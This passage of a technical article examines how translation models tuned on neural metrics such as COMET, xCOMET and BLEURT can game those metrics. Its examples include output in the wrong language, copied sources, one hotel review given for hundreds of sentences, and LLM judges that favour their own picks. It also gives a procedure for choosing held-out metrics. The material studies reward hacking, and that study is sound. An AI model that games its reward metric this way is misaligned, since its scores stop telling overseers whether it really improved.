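Each filter produced the best score on its own metric, but filtered data also scored higher than random data on most of the metrics, including chrF in two cases out of three. Choosing between the filters is harder, because the xCOMET filter ranks first of the three on xCOMET and last on MetricX. The filters also picked almost entirely different data. Based on the overlap the paper reports, the xCOMET and MetricX selections shared only about 30 of their 80,000 pairs.

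The bias towards the metric used for filtering is weaker than this table suggests. In the other three directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, the CometKiwi filter gave the best score on every metric in 26 of 27 comparisons, including all those made with xCOMET. For English to German, the xCOMET filter was harmful. It lowered chrF from 50.75 to 39.61, COMET from 69.34 to 65.46 and CometKiwi from 65.76 to 59.18, but raised reference-free xCOMET from 61.23 to 63.00, so a team that evaluated with xCOMET alone would have reported an improvement.

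To test for direct interference, they ran the MBR experiment described earlier, which used a metric to choose among 20 candidates from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized for translation. For English to Chinese, selection by COMET raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38 and improved MetricX from 1.40 to 1.30 errors, but chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75 and BLEURT from 72.89 to 72.55. Selection by BLEURT raised BLEURT to 74.33 and lowered COMET slightly to 87.06. In the other three translation directions, however, selection by either of these neural metrics raised both, and chrF and BLEU fell every time.

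The same thing happens with LLM judges. Pombal and colleagues repeated the test for Chinese to English with two existing language models trained as graders, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. When Prometheus 2 chose the outputs, its average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. InstructScore's choices raised its own score and lowered the other two by similar amounts. Each judge also scored the other's choices slightly above greedy output, so a second judge would have confirmed the gain. Both judges are old, and stronger ones may be harder to exploit, but a judge that chose the outputs can't serve as an independent check on them.

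### Reinforcement learning that raised BLEU as well

Optimizing a neural metric doesn't always lower lexical scores. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train T5-Large, an older and fairly small model, on four data sets. The reward was BLEU, COMET or COMET-QE (a reference-free predecessor of CometKiwi). All three metrics rose in all 12 combinations of data set and reward. They describe this as an improvement across all types of metrics, in contrast to MBR decoding.

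They also report BLEURT, which they did not use in any reward, filter or decoding step. It rose in one of the 12 combinations, stayed flat in two and fell in nine. The falls were small, at most 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, but frequent enough to take seriously.

This result doesn't show that the translations got worse, because the set of held-out metrics varies from run to run. On the two smaller data sets, which Ramos and colleagues didn't filter, COMET was also held out when BLEU was the reward, and it rose by 0.4 and 0.8 points. When COMET-QE was the reward, BLEU was held out, and it rose by 3.1 points on one of those data sets. So the held-out metrics disagree, and the study had no human raters to decide between them.

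On the larger English-to-French data set, choosing the best of 100 candidates by COMET-QE during decoding raised that score from 13.5 to 39.1 and lowered BLEU from 35.62 to 29.99. Reinforcement learning with the same metric raised COMET-QE only to 17.7, and BLEU rose to 36.25. Because decoding raised COMET-QE so much more, its lower BLEU doesn't by itself show that direct interference is worse. Ramos and colleagues also generated their training outputs with beam search, which stays close to the model's most likely outputs and so explores little. Longer training with more varied outputs might have produced results closer to those from decoding.

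### Why a different metric may not be independent

The usual remedy for interference is to optimize one metric and evaluate with another. Kovacs and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 128 candidates per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and 14 language pairs. When reference-free MetricX chose the outputs, scores improved over greedy decoding on five metrics from the COMET family and on reference-based MetricX. Human raters, who saw outputs in six of those language pairs, judged the chosen translations worse overall. Scores on the lexical metrics and a minority of the neural metrics, COMET-22 and BLEURT, had also fallen, which matched the human judgment.

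Shared training data explains much of this. COMET-22 was trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2020, *xCOMET* (2023) on ratings from 2017 to 2022, and MetricX-24 (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) on ratings from 2015 to 2022. If raters in those years overvalued fluent text, all three metrics could have learned to do so. COMET-22 and xCOMET also both build on versions of the pretrained encoder XLM-RoBERTa. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) based *CometKiwi* on the COMET framework and used references in an early stage of training, although the finished metric works without them.

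Sometimes two metric names refer to a single model. In MetricX-24 and MetricX-25, the main "Hybrid" and "Hybrid-QE" scores come from the same network, run with and without a reference. If a team filters its data with one and evaluates with the other, the evaluation metric is not held out.

Metrics that share a family name can also agree less with each other than with metrics from another family. Pombal and colleagues computed correlations between metrics across translations of the same source. CometKiwi correlated more strongly with reference-free MetricX (0.62), which comes from a different company, than with COMET (0.56). COMET correlated more strongly with reference-based MetricX (0.69). Whether metrics use a reference seems to affect how closely they agree about as much as who built them.

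Choosing metrics that weren't trained on the same ratings doesn't guarantee independence either. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) compared error-free translations of social media posts with severely flawed ones. Human scores were 88% lower for the flawed group, but CometKiwi scored it 7% higher, xCOMET 31% higher and BERTScore 9% higher, even though BERTScore compares words using a pretrained encoder and was never trained on ratings. The paper attributes the result to literal translation, which stays close to the source wording but loses slang and cultural references. That explanation is plausible, and a reader who knows the slang would notice the problem that all three metrics missed.

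Rescoring with a newer version of the optimized metric can be a useful but partial check. Juraska and colleagues found that MetricX-23 ranked a normal translation above the same text pasted twice in only 38% of cases, and a complete translation above a truncated one in 58%. For the main MetricX-24 model, the figures were 99% and 96%. Rescoring with the newer version would therefore expose a model that had learned to repeat itself under the old one, but would miss one that exploited an error common to both versions.

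### Choosing a held-out metric

With the inventory complete, the team can choose what to evaluate with:

1. Cross out every metric in the inventory, in all its sizes and versions, with or without a reference.
2. Among the rest, mark those that learned from the same ratings or use the same encoder as an optimized metric. Their gains count as weak evidence.
3. Measure how often the remaining candidates make the same mistakes as the optimized metric, on text of the right kind and language.
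4. Check that the candidates agree with human raters on similar systems.
5. Make the choice before training starts, and keep the scores away from whoever picks checkpoints. If someone changes the training because of a held-out score, that metric is no longer held out.

For the third step, the team needs some translations that people have rated. The partial correlation then estimates how closely two metrics $A$ and $B$ agree once the effect of the rated quality $Q$ is removed:

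$$r_{AB \cdot Q} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AQ}\,r_{BQ}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AQ}^2)(1 - r_{BQ}^2)}}.$$

The correlations from Pombal and colleagues and from Agrawal and colleagues give a rough illustration, with the same caveats as before. The correlation is 0.25 between CometKiwi and BLEU, 0.46 between CometKiwi and COMET, and 0.62 between COMET and BLEU. The more independent of the two remaining metrics is therefore BLEU after selection by CometKiwi, and CometKiwi after selection by COMET.

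The fourth step matters because independence alone isn't enough. Pombal and colleagues looked at a WMT24 entry that used COMET for MBR decoding and came first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human judgment. They measured how closely each metric agreed with human raters when comparing this entry with its competitors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET, the optimized metric, scored 0.828. The other neural metrics did no better (MetricX and CometKiwi scored 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820), and chrF did much worse, at 0.596. Evaluators therefore need to read held-out scores together and consider the errors each metric tends to make.

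*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) is a good model for the whole procedure. It used CometKiwi-22 only to choose among candidates. The evaluation used BLEU, chrF++, MetricX, xCOMET and Remedy (a trained metric related to Remedy-R), all with references, and human raters judged the English-to-Japanese outputs. xCOMET is the weak point, because when Kovacs and colleagues selected by CometKiwi-22, one version of xCOMET rose by 1.7 points while MetricX hardly changed. MetricX is therefore better evidence of real improvement than xCOMET.

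Suppose the German-to-English team from the opening example now compiles its own inventory:

| Step | What the team did | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Kept the best 300,000 of 5 million pairs | CometKiwi-22 |
| Distilled outputs | Added 50,000 translations that a larger model chose by MBR decoding | MetricX-24 |
| Preference pairs | Labelled the higher-scoring of two outputs as better | xCOMET, no reference |
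| Rewards | No reinforcement learning | None |
| Checkpoint choice | Kept the best of 30 checkpoints | COMET-22 |
| Decoding | Greedy | None |

The two metrics that rose, COMET and CometKiwi, were both optimized. Choosing among 30 checkpoints optimized COMET only mildly, but the filter and the preference labels came from closely related metrics. BLEU, which fell, is the only held-out metric of the three. It may have fallen because the new translations are freer, so it can't show on its own whether the model really improved. chrF would add little because its correlation with BLEU is 0.94. BLEURT wasn't used for optimization, but it is too similar to COMET to provide much independent evidence.

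That leaves an LLM judge, preferably from a different developer than the larger model, because judges tend to favour outputs from their own model family. The team could ask it to compare the old and new translations without telling it which is which. If it prefers the old ones, the gains on COMET and CometKiwi probably come from exploiting those metrics. If it prefers the new ones, the drop in BLEU looks more like a change of style, and it would be worth paying for a small set of human ratings to check.

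## Cases where lexical scores fell and translations improved

BLEU, the only held-out metric in the German-to-English team's results, fell. Several research groups have reported the same pattern after tuning on neural metrics. Most say the new translations are better but worded differently from the references, which can happen. But few of these groups had people check the translations, and the ratings they collected only partly support this explanation.

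### Why a better translation can overlap less with its reference

Most sentences have many good translations, and a lexical metric usually compares the output with only one of them. A model trained on text like the references learns their phrasing, and part of its BLEU score comes from that imitation. If a team then trains the model to optimize something else, such as a neural metric, the model can stop imitating that phrasing and still translate as accurately as before.

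*Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from the board game Go. Two systems translate into Chinese an English sentence defining *jōseki*, a studied sequence of moves. One reproduces most of the reference's wording but mistranslates the term, and scores 69 BLEU. The other uses the correct term but phrases the rest differently, and scores 43. Their COMET scores are nearly equal, at 0.774 and 0.789 respectively.

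The reference may also be stilted. Human translators tend to follow the structure of the source, which produces a style called translationese. A literal machine translation follows the same structure, so it matches such a reference better than natural phrasing does. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) reports that when linguists paraphrased existing references to counteract this, scores computed with the paraphrases agreed better with human judgments.

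Some references look wrong. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) includes a Chinese sentence that says someone called Martelly has joined Haiti's provisional electoral council for the fifth time in four years. The English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which leaves out Haiti and doesn't explain the abbreviation. GPT-4's translation supplies both, but the only run of words it shares with the reference is "in four years".

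This example comes from FLORES-200, a set of English sentences translated into some 200 languages, so the English "reference" is really the original. Michel Martelly was president of Haiti, and the sentence probably means that this was the fifth council of his presidency. The Chinese translator seems to have misread it. GPT-4 then translated the misreading faithfully, as the task required, but lost nearly all its overlap with the reference.

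The same quirk may explain a broader result. Xu and colleagues used two large reference-free metrics, xCOMET and KIWI-XXL (a CometKiwi model with about 10 billion parameters), to compare the FLORES-200 references with translations by ALMA-13B, a translation model built on Meta's Llama 2. For translation into English, ALMA-13B's output scored higher than the reference in 73% of cases on KIWI-XXL and 60% on xCOMET. For translation out of English, where the references are themselves translations, the figures were 42% and 35%.

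Xu and colleagues conclude that good machine translations can surpass human references. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from KIWI-XXL and xCOMET, the same two metrics they later used for training and evaluation. If these metrics overrate a certain kind of machine translation, they will also make the human references look worse by comparison.

Overlap with the references can also be suspiciously high. The WMT competition winner for Czech to English scored 64 BLEU, against 47 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored higher on both KIWI-XXL and xCOMET. Xu and colleagues suspect that the winner's developers had trained it on data very similar to the test set. A model like that would probably lose BLEU points after almost any further fine-tuning, whether or not its translations improved.

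### Translation models tuned on BLEURT

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* reports an early case in which people compared the translations. The experiment started from already trained models, all small by today's standards, that translated four languages into English. For each source sentence, the model produced ten candidates, and BLEURT scored them against the reference. Training then made the highest-scoring candidate more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one.

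The table shows the three directions that people evaluated. The last three columns give the percentage of comparisons in which raters found the tuned model better and worse than the original. The rest were ties.

| Direction into English | BLEU | BLEURT | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 → 28.94 | 0.167 → 0.195 | 21 / 19 | 17 / 20 | 23 / 12 |
| Russian | 34.20 → 33.07 | 0.086 → 0.155 | 26 / 19 | 22 / 22 | 25 / 18 |
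| Japanese | 28.81 → 20.75 | 0.154 → 0.202 | 26 / 29 | 24 / 22 | 22 / 20 |

For Romanian, the fourth direction, BLEU and BLEURT both rose slightly.

The study reports the BLEURT gains as relative increases, up to 80% for Russian. This makes them sound larger than they are, because BLEURT has no natural zero. The Russian gain was 0.069, while the scores of individual translations had a standard deviation of 0.48.

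Each pair of models got 50 comparison tasks per direction, with three crowd workers on each task. A translation won if at least two of the three preferred it, and the researchers discarded tasks where all three disagreed. Adequacy meant adding nothing irrelevant to the original, coverage meant leaving nothing out, and fluency meant reading well. The workers didn't need to know the source language and judged mainly by comparison with the reference. This should have disadvantaged translations worded differently from the reference, so it may have hidden some of the benefit of BLEURT tuning.

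Coverage improved in all three directions, while adequacy improved in two and got slightly worse in Japanese. Fluency hardly changed. The study concludes that BLEURT tuning produces meaningful improvements, but the numbers are small. Across the three directions, the tuned models won on coverage in 23% of comparisons and lost in 17%, which is at most 34 wins and 25 losses. If raters had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time.

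The Japanese result, a loss of 8 BLEU points, is the largest disagreement and shows the least sign of improvement. An average of 12 words changed per sentence, in sentences of about 26 words, and the raters were almost evenly divided, which suggests that BLEU exaggerated any damage. But with 50 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between wins and losses is about 20 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate loss of quality.

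The experiment also included models tuned on a smoothed version of BLEU, which receive less attention in its conclusions. They beat the original models 26% to 16% on adequacy and 22% to 16% on coverage, results at least as good as those of the BLEURT-tuned models. In direct comparisons, the BLEURT-tuned models were slightly ahead on both criteria. These differences are too small to establish that either reward was better.

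The researchers then read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 while smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. They judged 25 to be better than the original model's version, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In most of the better ones, the tuned model had used a word closer in meaning to the reference, such as "latest" instead of "modern" where the reference had "recent". The study doesn't describe this reading as blind, so it is weaker evidence than the crowd workers' votes. The researchers also found that BLEURT gave very different scores to two translations that differed only in a basketball player's surname. With longer training, the model might have learned to exploit errors like that one.

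*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) found that human evaluators preferred translations selected by MBR decoding with BLEURT to ordinary output, although the selected translations had lower BLEU scores. Lexical scores also fell in the MetricX experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, but raters found those translations worse. BLEU can therefore fall while a neural metric rises, whether the translations get better or worse.

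### What the ALMA-R results establish

Xu and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to show that such gains are real. They started with ALMA-13B and the FLORES-200 sentences, in ten directions between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Each source sentence had three translations: one by ALMA, one by GPT-4 and the human reference. They averaged each translation's KIWI-XXL and xCOMET scores, labeled the highest-scoring translation as preferred and the lowest as rejected, and dropped the middle one. They also added a small set of human preferences to the training data, which made little difference.

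The training method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to translation $y$ of source $x$, $y_w$ is the preferred translation and $y_l$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison. The part with $\sigma$ shrinks as the preferred translation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The last part shrinks as the preferred translation becomes more probable in absolute terms, which is what plain fine-tuning on preferred translations does.

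Xu and colleagues called the resulting model ALMA-R. These are its average scores before and after training:

| | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | KIWI-XXL | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, before | 35.82 | 84.59 | 73.96 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Into English, after | 35.45 | 85.21 | 74.79 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| Out of English, before | 31.87 | 87.00 | 75.02 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Out of English, after | 27.03 | 87.74 | 76.04 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

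BLEU fell in all five directions from English, by between 3.8 and 6.1 points. According to the 2024 curves from Kocmi and colleagues, when two systems differ by 3.35 BLEU points, raters agree with BLEU about which is better 85% of the time. The average loss of 4.8 points would therefore be a serious warning by itself. Xu and colleagues asked whether the translations had really improved or merely suited the metrics. They offered three arguments and a human evaluation as evidence that the improvement was real.

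They first rebuilt the preference data with only one metric, either KIWI-XXL or xCOMET, and retrained the model. Both scores rose each time. Training on one metric's preferences gave that metric's score an advantage of at most 0.44 points, so the model had not just learned to exploit errors peculiar to one metric. But the two metrics are closely related, and an error they share would also raise both scores.

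BLEURT, which was not used to build ALMA-R's preference data, also rose in every translation direction. This is better evidence of real improvement, although BLEURT too was trained on WMT ratings. COMET-22 rose with ALMA-R as well, but in the MetricX experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, BLEURT and COMET-22 both fell.

The remaining argument is that two other methods failed to raise the scores with the same data. One was plain fine-tuning on the preferred translations, and the other was direct preference optimization (DPO), an older method that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. Xu and colleagues reason that raising a metric without real improvement must therefore be difficult, and that CPO probably didn't benefit from metric bias either.

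Their own results undermine this. Plain fine-tuning slightly lowered KIWI-XXL and xCOMET out of English, but into English it raised xCOMET by 1.66 points, which was 70% of CPO's gain. DPO did fail in both directions, but adding CPO's likelihood term fixed it. With that term, DPO reached 89.05 on xCOMET into English, almost the same as CPO, and 93.53 out of English.

The reasoning also has a gap, because one method's failure to raise a metric, whatever the cause, is little evidence of where another method's gains come from. By the same logic, one could argue that because plain fine-tuning and DPO failed to improve the translations, CPO can't have improved them either.

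The human evaluation is much stronger evidence. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, 100 each, on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which model produced which translation. The average score was 4.86 for the original model and 5.16 for ALMA-R. The reported win ratios count ties as wins for both models. If ties count for neither, ALMA-R won about 37% of pairs and the original model 22%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Only one person judged each pair, so the result depends somewhat on the four raters' tastes.

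BLEU fell from 25.46 to 23.23 in the translation direction tested. On the 2024 curve, human raters would agree with a BLEU difference of that size almost 80% of the time, but here they preferred the new model, which makes this a good documented case of translations improving while BLEU fell.

The human ratings of Chinese to English don't settle the larger disagreement. That direction had the largest KIWI-XXL gain of any into English, 2.8 points compared with at most 0.8 for the others, so raters were more likely to find an improvement there. Xu and colleagues did not have anyone rate ALMA-R's translations out of English, where BLEU fell by twice or nearly twice as much.

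The ALMA-R paper's appendix contains a little human evidence about BLEU for translation out of English. To collect preference data, people compared Google Translate and GPT-4 translations of Wikipedia sentences. Into Chinese, GPT-4 won 412 times and Google 362 times, with 282 ties. Into German, GPT-4 won 435 to 418. On the WMT test data, Google had scored higher on BLEU in both directions, by 5.6 and 2.9 points. BLEU gaps as large as ALMA-R's can therefore occur without people preferring the higher-scoring system. But the human judgments and BLEU scores came from different texts, and the two systems were built separately, so the comparison can't show what happened to ALMA-R.

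### How the choice of training pairs can lower lexical scores

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues repeated the ALMA-R experiment and varied the sources of the translations in the training pairs. In the runs below, they used reference-free xCOMET to choose the preferred and rejected translations. All scores are for translation out of English.

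| Training | xCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Plain fine-tuning on preferred translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO, all three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO, no human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO, ALMA's own outputs only | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| CPO, ALMA's own outputs, adjusted pairs | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

CPO with all three sources lowered chrF by 1.8 points, similar to the drop in BLEU that Xu and colleagues had seen. Plain fine-tuning on the same preferred translations raised all three scores. This result also weakens the claim that plain fine-tuning can't raise metric scores for translation out of English.

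Without the human references, CPO raised chrF above its starting point, but about two thirds of the CometKiwi gain disappeared. The fall in chrF therefore came partly from how the researchers had assembled the preference data. This third possible explanation is compatible with either better translations or exploitation.

The other results don't fit very well with the idea that training on pairs with a rejected human reference teaches the model to avoid human wording. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues made the human reference the preferred translation in every pair, CPO lowered both neural scores and reduced chrF out of English to 39.81. When they used chrF to choose the pairs, the reference was automatically preferred, and chrF still fell, to 42.50. Plain fine-tuning on references didn't cause this damage.

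A more likely cause is the contrast between sources. If the preferred and rejected translations come from different writers, the model can reduce its training loss by exaggerating any difference between them, including differences unrelated to quality. It may also learn to avoid its own ordinary phrasing, much of which appears in the references. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that translations from one system have similar properties, which makes lexical scores less likely to become unstable.

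The runs with ALMA's own outputs sampled 50 translations per sentence and used pairs in which xCOMET scored one above the model's normal output and the other below it. Even the simpler version kept 72% of the CometKiwi gain and lost only 0.5 points of chrF. The best of nine tested ways to adjust the quality of the two translations kept 95% of the gain. This version was chosen by its xCOMET score on the same test set that the table reports, so its neural scores are probably a little too high.

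These results make it harder to argue that ALMA-R had to lose BLEU points to translate better, because nearly the same neural scores could be reached without most of the lexical loss. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used only automatic metrics and left human evaluation for future work, so the results don't show whether the higher neural scores meant better translations.

A team whose preference pairs mix outputs from different systems can run the same check by building new pairs from its own model's outputs and training again. If BLEU recovers and the gains on neural metrics remain, mixing sources probably caused most of the fall in BLEU.

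### Trading accuracy for naturalness

A translation may have become better in one respect and worse in another, whereas the explanations so far assume that it either got better or got worse. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd.

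They define accuracy as closeness in meaning to a reference or source, averaged over many texts. Naturalness is a property of a system's whole output. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could reliably tell its translations, taken together, from text originally written in the target language. The best accuracy possible at a required level of naturalness $N$ is

$$A(N) = \max_Q \{-\Delta(Q)\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad -D(Q_y, R_y) \ge N.$$

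Here $Q$ is a translation system and $\Delta(Q)$ is its average inaccuracy. $Q_y$ is the distribution of its outputs, $R_y$ is the distribution of text written in the target language, and $D$ is the distance between these distributions.

$A(N)$ cannot rise as $N$ rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. Flamich and colleagues also prove that the curve is concave for suitable distances, so near perfect accuracy, a small further gain in accuracy can require a large loss of naturalness. The definition alone allows a flat curve, where a system could have both. To rule this out, they argue that a perfectly accurate system's outputs depend on which texts people translate and how they translate them, so those outputs would match ordinary writing in the target language only by an unlikely coincidence.

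A system far below the curve can improve in accuracy and fluency at once, but a system on the curve can't, which would explain why the two stop rising together among the best systems. Flamich and colleagues found signs of this in human MQM ratings from WMT24, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. Among weaker systems, those with better accuracy ratings also had better fluency ratings, while among the strongest, those with better accuracy ratings had worse fluency ratings.

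One of the strong systems was Unbabel's COMET-optimized WMT24 entry. It rated well on accuracy and less well on fluency, which Flamich and colleagues attribute to the optimization. With so few top systems, the reversal could partly reflect which ones happened to enter.

The theory doesn't directly predict that COMET will rise while BLEU falls. Flamich and colleagues class BLEU, COMET and the reference-free metrics as accuracy metrics because each compares the output with a source or reference, but they acknowledge that neural metrics also have a strong fluency component. A model that moved towards more natural phrasing could therefore gain on COMET and lose on BLEU, though the opposite move is also possible, as Unbabel's entry suggests.

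Separate ratings for accuracy and fluency can show whether such a trade took place. In the BLEURT experiment, the combined fluency votes were even, at 21% each, while the coverage votes leaned towards the tuned models. These results show no sign of a trade, though the sample was small. When there is a trade, whether the new model is better depends on its use. Flamich and colleagues suggest favouring accuracy for legal and scientific texts and allowing more freedom in literature.

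### A lower BLEU score explained away in 2026

This disagreement still occurs with much newer models. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to decide when to look up background information before translating. After supervised fine-tuning, they applied reinforcement learning with a reward that was half COMET and half an LLM judge's score, minus penalties for malformed or overlong output. On one English-to-Chinese data set, this second stage raised COMET from 0.875 to 0.888 and the judge's score from 0.918 to 0.939, but BLEU fell from 55.34 to 52.37.

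Li and colleagues describe the drop in BLEU as expected. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write like the references, whereas the reward didn't include BLEU. This explains why BLEU fell, and the final model still scored well above the untuned model's 45.74. Some of the lost points may therefore have been ones the model had gained by imitating the references during supervised training. But exploiting the reward would also raise COMET and the judge's score while BLEU fell, so the explanation needs evidence independent of the reward.

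Some of their evidence meets that standard. They rescored translations with two other judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek 3.2. DeepSeek is the more independent of the two because the original judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. For English to German, the final model scored 36.84 BLEU, below the 38.18 of a rival trained by supervised fine-tuning that always looks up information. DeepSeek still found fewer errors in the final model's translations, with an average penalty of 2.57 points against 3.10 for the rival.

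Li and colleagues also had 20 native Chinese speakers rate English-to-Chinese translations in a blind evaluation. The final model's average penalty was 1.94 points, compared with 3.56 for the same rival and 6.32 for the untuned model. Twenty raters are enough to even out differences in taste, but they judged only 32 texts, half of them from the data set where BLEU fell by three points. With so few texts and no reported margin of error, a few texts that happened to suit the final model could account for much of its lead over the rival.

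The raters didn't see translations from the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning. Their judgments support the final model over a separately trained rival with a higher BLEU score, but they don't show whether the three-point fall during reinforcement learning was harmless. Li and colleagues had that checkpoint and could have tested this by adding its translations to the same blind comparison.

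## Cases where a neural score rose and translations got worse

BLEU can also fall while COMET rises because a model has partly stopped translating. In experiments published since 2023, models tuned on neural metrics have written in the wrong language, copied the source, or produced the same sentence for hundreds of different sources, while the optimized score kept rising. These failures are obvious to anyone who reads the outputs, but may not be clear from the scores, because a second neural metric sometimes rises as well.

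### Repeated training on the best of eight translations

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained translation models in rounds. Each round used about a thousand source sentences. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence, a reference-free metric scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. The updated model then wrote the translations for the next round.

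They tried this in 12 settings, combining three metrics, two models and two groups of languages. The models were Llama-2-7B and NLLB-200-1.3B, Meta's dedicated translation model for 200 languages. One language group had plenty of training data (English with German and Chinese) and the other had less (Ukrainian with English and Czech). The models and metrics are old now, but newer ones have failed in the same way.

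COMET-22 rose in all 12 settings. BLEURT, which was not part of any reward, fell in four. Three of those drops were between 7.5 and 19.2 points, and they came from the runs of NLLB on the low-resource languages, one for each reward metric. The table shows the run that used COMET-QE-DA, a predecessor of CometKiwi.

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
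| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |
| Average | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 39.5 → 20.7 |

When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found that many were in the wrong language. The damage varied by direction, which the averages don't show. English to Ukrainian improved on every metric, while the other three directions collapsed on BLEURT and chrF. COMET scored those three between 65 and 74 points, and its average rose only because one of them, Czech to Ukrainian, had started far below that range.

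The same reward did not damage Llama-2-7B's translations in this way. On the same low-resource languages, Llama's COMET score rose from 74.3 to 82.6, BLEURT from 58.6 to 69.6 and chrF from 38.2 to 48.5. So if optimizing a metric works well with one model, that is weak evidence that it is safe with another.

### How a rare error takes over

The failure starts with a few outputs that the metric scores too high. He et al. cite a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. A correct English translation scored 2.84 on COMET-QE-DA. A version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58, although the task called for English.

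Choosing the best of eight makes such errors more common in the training data than in the model's own output. If a share $p$ of candidates contains the error and the metric always prefers it, the error enters the training data for a share

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

of the sources. An error rate of 1% becomes 8%. If the updated model then makes the error 8% of the time, the next round produces 47%, and the one after that 99%.

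Real training is slower, because one round changes the model only a little and the metric doesn't always prefer the error. But He et al. observed a similar curve, in which outputs of the wrong length or in the wrong language could stay rare through the early and middle stages of training and then surge. A team that inspects a sample halfway through may find almost nothing wrong.

To fix this, they prevented a translation from winning if a language identification program put it in the wrong language, or if its length relative to the source fell outside a range that covered only the most common half of the length ratios in the training data. With these penalties, the NLLB run in the table averaged 79.3 on COMET, 65.9 on BLEURT and 49.8 on chrF, all well above the starting point.

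In Czech to Ukrainian, however, the model without the penalties had a higher COMET score than the model with them (73.8 against 72.0) but a much lower BLEURT score (30.1 against 55.1). A team choosing between the two by COMET in that direction would have picked the broken model.

Professional translators compared the penalized Llama model with its starting point on translation between English and Chinese. They judged it better or equally good in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. Nobody rated the NLLB models, so the evidence that those got worse is the lexical and BLEURT scores and the researchers' own reading, which is enough when the output is in the wrong language.

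He and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties don't catch fluent invented content of normal length, and that language identification is unreliable for languages with very little data. They also acknowledge that BLEURT could be inflated, since most metrics were trained on the same WMT ratings. They also tried minimum risk training, but it overoptimized the metric too and stayed unstable even with penalties.

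### A hotel review as a universal translation

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, had already used minimum risk training to look for flaws in metrics. The method minimizes

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y}, y),$$

where $x$ is a source, $y$ its reference, $\hat{y}$ a candidate translation and $\Delta$ the loss that the metric assigns to it. Training lowers the sum by moving probability towards candidates with good scores. Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates per source and small translation models, and optimized one metric at a time.

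Optimizing an English-to-German model for BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% and reduced its BLEU score to zero. The model gave 689 of the 3,003 test sentences the same German translation, which praises a hotel's location and obliging staff. Another 386 got a version that differed only in one capital letter. This text got high BLEURT scores even against references that had nothing to do with hotels.

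The table shows how other metrics had changed when BLEURT peaked. All changes are percentages of the starting score, so a fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. UniTE is a trained metric that can score a translation using only the reference.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET | UniTE, reference only | Steps to BLEURT peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0 | −100.0 | −107.5 | −435.0 | −423.1 | 5,750 |
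| English to Chinese | +29.0 | −96.8 | −95.1 | −349.4 | −465.7 | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2 | −51.2 | −21.4 | −8.0 | −10.4 | 1,400 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +12.0 | +18.7 | 550 |
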